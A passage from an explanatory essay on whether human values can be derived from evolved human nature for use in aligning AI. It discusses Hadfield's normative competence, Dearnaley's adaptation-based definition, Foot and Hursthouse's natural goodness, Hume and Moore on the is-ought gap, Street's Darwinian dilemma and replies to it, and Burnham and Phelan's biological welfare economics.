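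So the hill experiment, once the leading evidence that people are born favouring kindness, is now very weak evidence for it. A preference for helpers could still be innate and mature later, as sexual desire does, but by then children have also learned a great deal from other people.

### Culture and institutions

The differences between the Machiguenga and the Lamalera suggest that a society's way of life affects what its members consider fair. The legal scholar and economist Gillian Hadfield thinks this is true of values in general. In *Alignment is social*, Hadfield (2025) argues that people in a group reach shared judgements about what is acceptable by talking, arguing, and criticising or punishing those who break the rules. In her account, this process is organised by institutions, which include courts, legislatures and settled patterns of discussion around a fire. She rejects the idea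 that values are in people's heads, where engineers can collect them as data.

For example, she reports that in the hunter-gatherer groups researchers know about, anyone in camp when food arrives gets to eat, even if they did nothing to collect it. But someone who never contributes can face criticism or expulsion. A machine could not deduce this combination of rules from facts about hunger and the general human wish to cooperate. It would have to observe who gets fed and who gets criticised.

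Some rules have no direct effect on anyone's welfare. Hadfield calls these "silly rules" and argues that they help maintain a group's whole system of norms. For example, many mourners wear black to funerals in some countries, while many wear white in others. Wearing the wrong colour can still offend a grieving family, so a machine whose goal was to treat the family well would need information about the local rule.

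Hadfield wants AI systems to have what she calls normative competence, the ability to enter an unfamiliar community and work out what its members find acceptable. She thinks any human adult could do this anywhere, at any time in history. Her laboratory has begun to test whether AI agents do it better when they pay special attention to what others punish. This approach is compatible with an evolutionary one, since she believes humans evolved the ability to share norms and other primates lack it. But on her view, evolution would explain why people have norms, not what most of those norms are.

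A machine that learned this way would also learn cruel norms. In South Carolina in 1850, it would have seen people punished for helping others escape slavery.

### Moral change

In 1770, slavery was legal almost everywhere in the Americas. In 1888, Brazil became the last country there to abolish it. Human genes hardly changed between those years, so defining human values by inherited adaptations would produce the same set of values for both. If that set includes opposition to slavery, many people in 1770 were wrong about their own values. If it doesn't, the definition leaves out a value that people held in 1888.

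Dearnaley could reply that the sense of fairness is inherited and that abolitionists applied it to more people. This is plausible, since slaveholders also had ideas about fair treatment but did not extend them to the people they enslaved. If so, however, the decision about whom to include came from something other than the inherited sense of fairness.

*Human Values Are Contingent*, from If Anyone Builds It, the companion website to a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, attributes part of the change to Christian universalism, the belief that God made all human beings and gave them equal status. It argues that humanity might not have come to oppose slavery without specific religious beliefs, and that nobody knows whether a society can remain universalist for a century or two after people stop holding those beliefs.

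Quakers and evangelical Christians did lead much of the British campaign against slavery. But slaveholders quoted the Bible too, and enslaved people in Haiti won their freedom through a revolt that began in 1791. Henrich and colleagues found in later games, published in 2010, that Christians and Muslims tended to make more equal offers than followers of local religions. This fits the website's account, but it is a correlation and concerns money, not slavery. Religion was probably one of several causes. The other causes people usually suggest, such as revolts, newspapers and economic change, are also historical events that nobody could have predicted from human biology.

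### People unlike their neighbours

Even a complete list of the values that most people share would omit what matters most to some individuals. A machine that began with Sarma and Hay's seven systems would predict that a celibate monk wants a mate. Observing him could correct that prediction, but the more weight the machine gave to its starting assumptions, the more evidence it would need. As Armstrong and Mindermann showed, his behaviour alone could never rule out the possibility that he wants a partner and is making a mistake by not looking for one.

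Dearnaley's definition avoids this error by omitting whatever people disagree about, but this excludes a lot. One reader of his essay pointed out that people often split about evenly over values that cannot be satisfied individually, as they do in politics. In 2009, Jesse Graham, Jonathan Haidt and Brian Nosek reported that American liberals based their moral judgements mainly on care and fairness, while conservatives gave more equal weight to these and to loyalty, authority and purity. Omitting everything the two groups dispute would leave out many of the decisions people ask governments to make.

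Dearnaley allows that some differences in people's values might follow a shared rule. If people who grow up in a dangerous society consistently care more about cohesion and less about individual freedom, that tendency could be an adaptation, in which case his definition would include it. He has not specified what machines should do if 96 to 98% of people share the genetic basis of a value and the rest do not.

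More knowledge would settle some disagreements. If Anyone Builds It gives the example of leaded petrol, which legislators with very different politics agreed to restrict once it was clear that lead damaged children's brains. It predicts that other disagreements would survive even perfect knowledge, but that a large majority would choose to prevent the death of all life on Earth.

A small set of shared values would be very useful if it kept a machine from doing something like that. Dearnaley argues that it would also favour keeping options open, because people may later regret any choice they cannot reverse. He suggests treating survival as a hard constraint and flourishing as a softer one, which seems a sensible way to use an incomplete ranking. But a machine that knew only the shared values could ensure that everyone survived and still leave the monk without a monastery.

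### Questions that no ancestor faced

Dearnaley considers a future in which scientists can transfer a human mind to a computer. He thinks such a mind should count morally, because its motives would be the product of evolution. But people also have the intuition that every member of a society should count equally, and their ancestors never had to apply it to a person who could copy herself. Suppose a town has 100 voters and one of them makes 200 copies of herself. If each copy has a vote, she and her copies have 201 of the 300 votes and can win every election.

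Dearnaley suggests either making it expensive to create copies or having the copies share one person's moral weight. Most people would probably agree that the woman should not control the town. Their sense of fairness is less helpful if the copies have lived apart for 20 years, with different jobs and families. Giving each of them 1/201 of a vote would then seem unfair, but giving each a full vote would reward her for making copies.

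Dearnaley takes a firmer position on AI systems. People tend to sympathise with anything that acts like a person, which worked well when everything intelligent had evolved. But engineers might be able to build a machine that cares only about human well-being and doesn't want moral consideration for itself. He calls it a category error to give such a machine moral weight, and warns that giving rights to superhuman machines not aligned with human interests could lead to human extinction. He predicts that people who had evolved alongside well-aligned machines would feel no need to give them rights.

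One reader answered that they care about a sentient being's suffering whatever evolution implies, and that people could care about an AI system without endangering themselves, for instance by storing it until they knew how to treat it properly. Dearnaley said he would have no problem with that if it were feasible.

The reader's sympathy is an evolved response to other minds, so Dearnaley's own definition seems to count it among human values. His caution is reasonable because almost everyone wants to avoid extinction. But his prediction is about people who evolved alongside machines, so it cannot show what people value now.

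### Tribalism and pleasure in an enemy's suffering

A machine that learned its values from human nature would also learn some that many people reject. Sarma and Hay's list includes rage, with its feelings of triumph. Byrnes's proposed social circuit would make an enemy's displeasure rewarding. In a small 2011 brain-imaging study by Mina Cikara, Matthew Botvinick and Susan Fiske, baseball fans took pleasure in seeing a rival team fail. Fans who showed more activity in a reward-related area of the brain at those moments said they were more willing to harm the rival's fans. Even the values in Curry and colleagues' survey can support cruelty, since a man who joins a raid on a neighbouring village may be both brave and helpful to his group.

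Many people would agree with Mineault and colleagues' plan to discard rewards that lead to aggression. But the rewards they would keep also come from human biology, so the choice of which to keep depends on a standard other than biology.

Dearnaley and one of his readers disagreed about whether evolutionary psychology could supply such a standard. The reader argued that universalism, the view that everyone matters equally, is "a late and strange development", and that deriving values from evolutionary psychology would more likely lead to tribalism. Dearnaley agreed that this was true on the savannah. But he thought that intelligent people in a connected world of eight billion, some of them with nuclear weapons, should treat the whole species, along with its pets, as their tribe. He called thinking in small tribes maladaptive. The reader replied that technologically advanced tribalists were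 destroying each other at that moment.

Dearnaley's argument gives people a strong reason not to start a nuclear war, but a weaker one to care about everybody. A small nation with no weapons and little to trade could not do much to help or harm a powerful neighbour. If the neighbour seized its land, the conquerors might leave more descendants. In that case their tribalism would not be biologically maladaptive, and anyone who objected to the conquest would need a reason that does not depend on fitness.

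The reader may also be too pessimistic. In *Is Evolved Human Nature an Obstacle to Moral Progress?*, Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell discuss conservatives who use evolutionary theory to support their doubts about moral progress. Buchanan and Powell argue elsewhere that people evolved to become hostile to outsiders when they see signs of danger, such as disease or competition for resources, and that they can be more inclusive when they are safe. If so, human nature allows both tribalism and universalism. A machine could use this theory to predict when people would become more tribal, but not to decide whether to encourage tribalism.

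### When adaptations no longer fit

Dearnaley treats tribalism much like the taste for sugar, and for such harmful adaptations he resorts to something close to Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition. A reader concluded that Dearnaley's proposal continues Yudkowsky's instead of replacing it, because it first identifies people's values and then extrapolates them. Dearnaley largely agreed and admitted he had oversimplified by calling his proposal an alternative.

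Dearnaley still sees two differences between his view and Yudkowsky's. Yudkowsky relies entirely on reflection, whereas Dearnaley would use it mainly where adaptations have become harmful, and might extrapolate only part of the way. Dearnaley also regards the ability to reflect and override an instinct as itself an adaptation. On this view, a person who reads a warning label and puts the biscuits back is acting on human nature as much as one who eats them.

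To apply this, a machine would have to identify which adaptations had become harmful. If "harmful" means bad for fitness, the desire for sex would be a clearer example than the taste for sugar, because in people who use contraception it may produce no children. But a couple who enjoy sex and want no more children usually see nothing to correct. If "harmful" means leading to results people would regret, the machine has to predict what they would regret before it can identify which adaptations to question.

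## Does what people evolved to value settle what is good?

If a couple use contraception and see nothing wrong with their desire for sex, they are judging that desire by a standard other than reproductive fitness. Some philosophers have looked for such a standard in human nature.

### The human function

Aristotle makes the best-known attempt to derive the human good from human nature in the *Nicomachean Ethics*, written in the fourth century BC. He argues that a thing with a function is good when it performs that function well, as a good flute player plays well and a good eye sees well. He thinks it would be strange if carpenters, eyes and hands all had functions but human beings had none. He looks for the human function in what sets people apart. Plants also grow, and horses also perceive, but only people can guide their lives by reason. He concludes that the human good is a life of rational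 activity done well, which requires virtues such as courage and justice.

The argument is weakest where it moves from carpenters and eyes to human beings. A carpenter has a function because people want tables, and an eye has one because an animal needs to see, but it isn't obvious what a whole human being is for. Looking for what is distinctive about people doesn't settle it either, since, as the philosopher Bernard Williams pointed out, people are also unusual in killing things for fun.

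Philippa Foot revived the approach in *Natural Goodness* (2001) without claiming that people exist for a purpose. She builds on Michael Thompson's account of how we describe living things. "Oaks have deep roots" describes how oaks live, not what happens to most of them, since most oak seedlings die before they grow deep roots. An oak needs deep roots to stay upright, so an oak with shallow roots is defective, whatever people want from the tree. Foot thinks we can judge people in the same way. Human beings need to cooperate to get what they need, and they cannot cooperate for long without trusting one another's promises. Someone who breaks promises whenever it suits him is therefore defective as a human being.

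Rosalind Hursthouse gives a fuller test in *On Virtue Ethics* (1999). In a social animal, good traits promote the individual's survival, the continuation of its species, its characteristic enjoyments and freedom from pain, and the good functioning of its group. Unlike other animals, people pursue these ends by acting on what they see as good reasons, so a celibate monk can still live a good human life. Foot regards an inability to reproduce as a defect, but not necessarily the choice to remain celibate, because she thinks human good differs from the good of plants and animals.

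William FitzPatrick objects in *Teleology and the Norms of Nature* (2000) that biological functions ultimately serve reproduction, not the organism's welfare. For example, the male antechinus, a small Australian marsupial, mates so intensely during his only breeding season that stress hormones wreck his immune system and he dies. He has done well by the standard of fitness, but it would be odd to call this good for him. Human jealousy and aggression could likewise be working exactly as they did in ancestral environments.

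Foot can reply that she uses "function" in its everyday sense, to mean the part a trait plays in an organism's life, not the effect that explains how it evolved. This answers FitzPatrick, but it means evolutionary biology no longer directly supports her conclusions. She needs another way to decide what belongs in the description of human life. For thousands of years, people have both made promises to their neighbours and raided them. If she leaves out the raids because they are bad, she is already relying on a judgement about what is good.

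John McDowell raises a different problem in *Two Sorts of Naturalism* (1995) by imagining a wolf that acquires the power to reason. The wolf knows that wolves need to hunt in packs, but he can now ask why he should join in when he could rest and share the kill. Telling him that a good wolf hunts doesn't help, because he wants to know why he should be a good wolf.

Foot answers that responding well to reasons is part of being a good human being, so someone who sees that he has most reason to keep his promise has no further question to ask. McDowell thinks that a good upbringing gives people a second nature, which lets them recognise reasons for acting well. He thinks they can question any of these reasons only by relying on other such reasons. Both answers are plausible, but they depend on an account of good reasons that nobody could get by studying how the species lives.

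### What Hume and Moore ruled out

David Hume complained in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) that writers on morality move from claims about what is to claims about what ought to be without explaining how the second follow from the first. He is usually read as meaning that facts alone never entail a conclusion about what anyone ought to do. There are trivial exceptions, since "tea is a drink" entails "either tea is a drink or everyone ought to drink it", but nobody can use such a deduction to find out what to do.

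Here are three arguments for the conclusion that parents ought to care for their children:

| Premises | Does the conclusion follow? |
|---|---|
| Parents evolved to care for their children | No |
| Parents evolved to care for their children, and people ought to do what they evolved to do | Yes, but the second premise would also justify any raids that people evolved to make |
| Children suffer unless their parents care for them, and parents ought to keep their children from suffering | Yes, whether or not the caring evolved |

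Hume's point blocks only arguments that draw an "ought" from premises that contain none. Biological facts can matter a great deal once people accept a premise about what is good or bad. Doctors who already thought pain was bad had a strong reason to give newborns anaesthetics once they accepted that newborns feel pain. Biology can also show that a moral demand is impossible to meet.

Some "oughts" seem to follow from facts about function. *Naturalistic Moral Realism and Evolutionary Biology* discusses the example of a heart, which ought to circulate blood and fails to do so properly during a heart attack. But this "ought" is only a standard for hearts. A soldier who throws himself on a grenade stops his own heart from doing what it ought to do, and facts about the heart's function don't settle whether he acted wrongly.

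Evidence that a moral attitude is innate doesn't show that what it favors is good. Felis (2009), in *Evolved Value and the Foundations of Ethical Theory*, discusses experiments in which chimpanzees, monkeys and dogs reacted badly to unfair treatment. These suggest that natural selection can produce a dislike of unfairness. But researchers looked for this dislike because they already valued fairness, so citing the results as evidence that fairness is good would be circular.

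Felis nevertheless thinks he can derive an ethical theory from evolution. He proposes that what has intrinsic value for an organism is whatever benefits its fitness, and that cultural selection extends what people value to include every other human being. The first claim supplies the evaluative premise the argument needs. The couple who use contraception would reject it, because they don't think having fewer children makes their lives worse.

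In *Principia Ethica* (1903), G. E. Moore gave a general argument against definitions of this kind. If "good" meant "conducive to fitness", anyone who understood the words would know that whatever is conducive to fitness is good, just as they know that a bachelor is unmarried. But people can sensibly ask whether it is good for a powerful nation to conquer a weak one, even if the conquerors would leave more descendants. Moore concluded that "good" doesn't mean "conducive to fitness". He thought the question would stay open for any other natural property, including pleasure.

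The argument concerns what words mean. Water is H₂O, but "water" doesn't mean "H₂O", and a person who understood both terms could once have wondered whether water was H₂O. Goodness might similarly turn out to be some natural property, even if the word "good" doesn't mean that property. Philosophers who believe this still need a reason to identify goodness with one property rather than another. Chemists could test what water is made of, but it is hard to think of an experiment that would show whether goodness is fitness or happiness.

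Even a successful identification might not tell people what to do. Clarke-Doane (2026) argues in *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual* that someone could know all the facts about what he ought to do and still face the question of what to do. This question resembles the rational wolf's, but it concerns morality as a whole.

### Explaining a judgement and justifying it

Ayala (2014), like Hadfield, thinks that biology explains why people have values, while culture explains which ones they hold. In *Evolution and Value*, he compares values with language. Evolution gave people the ability to speak, but history explains why some speak Spanish. He argues that evolution likewise gave people the abilities that moral judgement requires: foreseeing the results of their actions, seeing some results as better than others, and choosing. He adds that a society's values cannot last long if they directly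 conflict with its members' biology.

Ayala's explanation of where values come from leaves open whether they are right. People evolved brains that can learn arithmetic, and most adults believe that 7 × 8 is 56 because they were taught it at school, but neither fact makes the answer correct. If evolution also influenced which moral judgements people make, as the near-universal approval of helping relatives suggests, that would not show that those judgements are correct, and it might even be a reason to doubt them.

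### Street's Darwinian dilemma

Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, develops this doubt into an argument against realism about value. Realists believe that some things are good, or some actions right, whatever anyone thinks or feels about them, even after reflection. Citrini (2022), in *Moorean Metaethics and Evolutionary Metaethics*, traces such arguments to a search for alternatives to moral realism that Moore, himself a realist, set off without meaning to. Street's argument has four steps:

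1. Natural selection has had an enormous influence on which evaluative judgements people make.
2. Realists must say either that this influence is unrelated to the independent truths about value or that it is related to them.
3. If it is unrelated, most of our evaluative judgements are probably mistaken, which is hard to believe.
4. If it is related, then natural selection must have favoured ancestors who could detect these truths, and this is poor science.

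She supports the claim about selection by imagining people with reversed values. They would treat a threat to their lives as a reason to seek it out, or someone's kindness as a reason to harm him. Such people would leave few descendants, and real people almost everywhere judge the opposite. Chimpanzees also seem to feel drawn to help those who have groomed or fed them.

Street thinks selection gave people simpler tendencies, like a bird's urge to feed its young, rather than fully formed judgements, and that these tendencies influenced the judgements people later made. If humans had evolved more like lions, men might often feel called upon to kill other men's children, and women might not hold it against them. Street acknowledges that the evolutionary details are speculative, but her argument depends only on the general outline.

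Street argues that if selection had nothing to do with the truth about what is good, forming our values under its influence would be like setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer. We might arrive, but only by luck. A realist could answer that people also reflect on their values, as a sailor corrects course with a compass. Street replies that people can test their evaluative judgements only against other evaluative judgements. If nearly all of these came from an unreliable source, so did the ones people use as tests.

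Most realists would rather say that selection led people towards the truth. Street quotes the philosopher Derek Parfit's suggestion that selection favoured humans for their ability to respond to reasons, as it favoured cheetahs for their speed. She thinks a better explanation is that value judgements prompted our ancestors to respond to situations in ways that raised their fitness, much as a reflex pulls a hand away from a hot stove. The judgement that we should help those who help us, for example, would have done this whether or not it was true.

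Her explanation is simpler because it leaves out independent truths about value. It also covers judgements that many people now reject, such as the judgement that outsiders deserve worse treatment. Ancestors who favoured their own group may have helped their relatives or people likely to help them in return. A realist who rejects that judgement can hardly explain why people make it by saying that their ancestors detected a truth.

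The argument doesn't undermine beliefs about predators. To explain why it helped our ancestors to believe that a lion was nearby, we have to mention lions, which could eat them. But we can explain why moral beliefs helped them without assuming that any of those beliefs were true.

### How realists reply

Some realists defend the idea that selection favoured detecting moral truths. Artiga (2015), in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, argues that the three main objections to it fail. One version identifies moral truths with truths about which practices help people to cooperate. Ancestors who recognised that cheating drives partners away would then have known something moral as well as useful. Street replies that proposals of this type postpone the problem. A realist has to claim that goodness would be connected with cooperation even if people had evolved to value something else. But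 selection could have influenced the judgement that cooperation is what matters.

Enoch (2010), in *The epistemological challenge to metanormative realism*, accepts that moral truths cause nothing, so our ancestors could not have detected them. He explains the match between beliefs and truths by a third factor, much as two clocks can show the same time without affecting each other because someone set both correctly. The factor he proposes is that survival is usually good, at least because it makes other good things possible. Selection favoured beliefs that tend to promote survival, such as that people should feed their children. If survival is good, many of these beliefs will be roughly true, even though their truth played no part in producing them.

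The obvious objection is that Enoch assumes survival is good, and evolution would have given him this belief whether or not it was true. He can answer that he is trying to explain a correlation, not to convince someone who doubts every value. We also rely on our senses when we explain why our senses are reliable. But a reasoning lion could likewise assume that it is good to kill a rival's cubs, and then explain how evolution led lions to see this. Enoch would say that the lion's assumption is false, and he may be right, but we can't tell from the explanation itself which of them started from a true assumption.

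Enoch's account also leaves some luck unexplained, since selection might have favoured something bad. He considers it progress to replace many coincidences, one for each true belief, with a single coincidence between survival and the good. The account offers limited help in learning values from biology. Favouring one's own group may have promoted survival just as feeding children did, so we cannot use the third factor to determine which of the two is right.

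According to its abstract, *Reason monolithism* (2023) argues that T. M. Scanlon's form of realism needs no tracking relation and therefore escapes Street's version of the dilemma, but runs into another.

Realists often appeal to pain, which seems bad whatever anyone thinks about it. Street asks what makes a sensation painful. After certain drugs or operations, some patients report that they have the same sensation but no longer mind it. If the sensation is still pain, it is hard to see why these patients have any reason to stop it for its own sake. If it is pain only when the patient minds it, its badness depends on an attitude. Realists can reasonably accept this and say they meant only that pain's badness does not depend on people's considered beliefs. But this makes pain less useful as an example of a value that is independent of everything we feel.

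### A constructivist answer

Street herself holds that value comes from the attitudes of creatures that value things. She illustrates this with a form of constructivism. On this view, people have a reason to do something if they would still think so after testing all their evaluative judgements against one another, a state philosophers call reflective equilibrium. Natural selection supplied many of the judgements people start with, which explains why what is good for them overlaps with what evolution led them to value.

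People can still be wrong. Suppose a man thinks it is acceptable to treat foreigners worse than his neighbours, but also thinks that birthplace is an accident and that nobody deserves worse treatment because of an accident. If his judgement about foreigners would not survive reflection, it is mistaken even if he never reflects on it.

The difficulty is that someone could start with different values. Philosophers discuss an imaginary, perfectly consistent Caligula who cares only about torturing people. Reflection would give him no reason to stop, because he has no other values that conflict with it. Street accepts this consequence in later work, but adds that the rest of us would have every reason to stop him. Many people find that too weak, because they think he would be making a mistake about how to live. Realists can say that he is mistaken, but they need to explain how anyone knows this.

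### What this means for learning values from biology

These positions agree that biology can help to explain what people value. They disagree about what would follow from a complete explanation.

| Position | What makes a value right | How it would treat an evolved value |
|---|---|---|
| Natural goodness | It belongs to living well as a human being | Asks what part it plays in a good human life |
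| Realism | It matches a truth that doesn't depend on anyone's attitudes | As possible evidence that may be mistaken, even if everyone shares it |
| Constructivism | It survives testing against a person's other values | As a starting point that she may revise |

Suppose that researchers proved that people evolved to care less about foreigners, and that nearly everyone would still care less about them after long reflection. A moral realist could say that nearly everyone was wrong, but a constructivist could say this only about people whose other values conflicted with caring less about foreigners. Dearnaley sets moral realism aside when he defines human values as evolved adaptations. This is reasonable if he only wants to know what people value, but he can then criticise a shared value only by appealing to people's other values.

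In practice, a realist would have trouble using the extra freedom. No instrument detects independent moral truths, so she too would compare her judgements with one another and revise those that fit badly. She and the constructivist might reflect in the same way and reach the same conclusion about foreigners. If their reflection went wrong, though, she would think they had both missed a moral truth, and he would deny that there was anything more to find.

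### Evolved preferences and economic policy

Welfare economics is the branch of economics that judges policies, and it has to do so even though philosophers disagree about what is good. It relies on people's preferences, but Burnham and Phelan (2023) argue in *Biological welfare economics* that these are a poor guide to whether a society is doing well, because natural selection shaped them to spread genes.

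One of their targets is consumer surplus, the difference between the most a buyer would pay for something and its price. Suppose that a car costs $40,000 to make and sells for $60,000 to someone who would have paid $70,000. The maker gains $20,000 and the buyer gains $10,000. Economists can add up such gains and compare them with what a policy costs other people. Burnham and Phelan give four reasons to distrust the buyer's part of the total:

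- People get used to what they buy, as Rayo and Becker's model of happiness would predict, so it pleases them less than they expected.
- Mismatch makes people want things that harm them, such as heroin.
- People care about their relative position, so one person's gain can make a neighbour feel worse off.
- Selection rewarded success in the environment of the time, so there is no reason to expect people to care enough about the distant future.

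They apply this to Tuvalu, a Pacific country of about 12,000 people that rising seas may cover within decades. By their account, welfare economics would justify letting it sink if enough people gained from cheaper goods. Suppose each resident's loss is worth $1 million, or $12 billion in total, and eight billion people each save $2 on a television, for a larger total gain of $16 billion. If people soon get used to their cheaper televisions and the real gain is only $1 each, the total gain falls to $8 billion, which is less than the loss, so Tuvalu should survive.

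This calculation supports Burnham and Phelan less than it seems to, because they also say that people adapt to losses. If the residents' loss also halves, to $6 billion, letting the islands sink again comes out ahead. Adaptation is a reason to distrust both numbers, but it doesn't generally show which policy is better.

Burnham and Phelan also overstate their case about pain. They claim that economics cannot explain why women often choose to have children despite agonising labour, because economics assumes that people seek happiness and avoid pain. But a utility function only has to represent what a woman prefers, so it can rank having a child and the pain above having neither without implying that labour is pleasant or that parents are happier.

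Burnham and Phelan's stronger point is that satisfying such a preference need not make anyone's life better. They think that even addicts would benefit if the world forgot how to make fentanyl, an extremely powerful opioid. Many addicts would probably agree. But a preference's evolutionary origin cannot discredit it, because people's love for their children and their wish to save Tuvalu have evolutionary roots too. Burnham and Phelan need a standard for separating the craving for fentanyl from the love of children, and they accept that biology doesn't provide one. They accuse welfare economists of the "naturalistic fallacy", by which they mean assuming that whatever is natural is good. Moore introduced the phrase for attempts to define "good".

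They would still use consumer surplus to predict how hard people will resist a policy. American drinkers resisted Prohibition so fiercely that the country repealed it. A kilogram of rhinoceros horn can sell for more than $100,000, partly because some buyers wrongly believe that it cures cancer. A government can use that price to predict that protecting rhinos will be expensive, but not to decide whether it should protect them.
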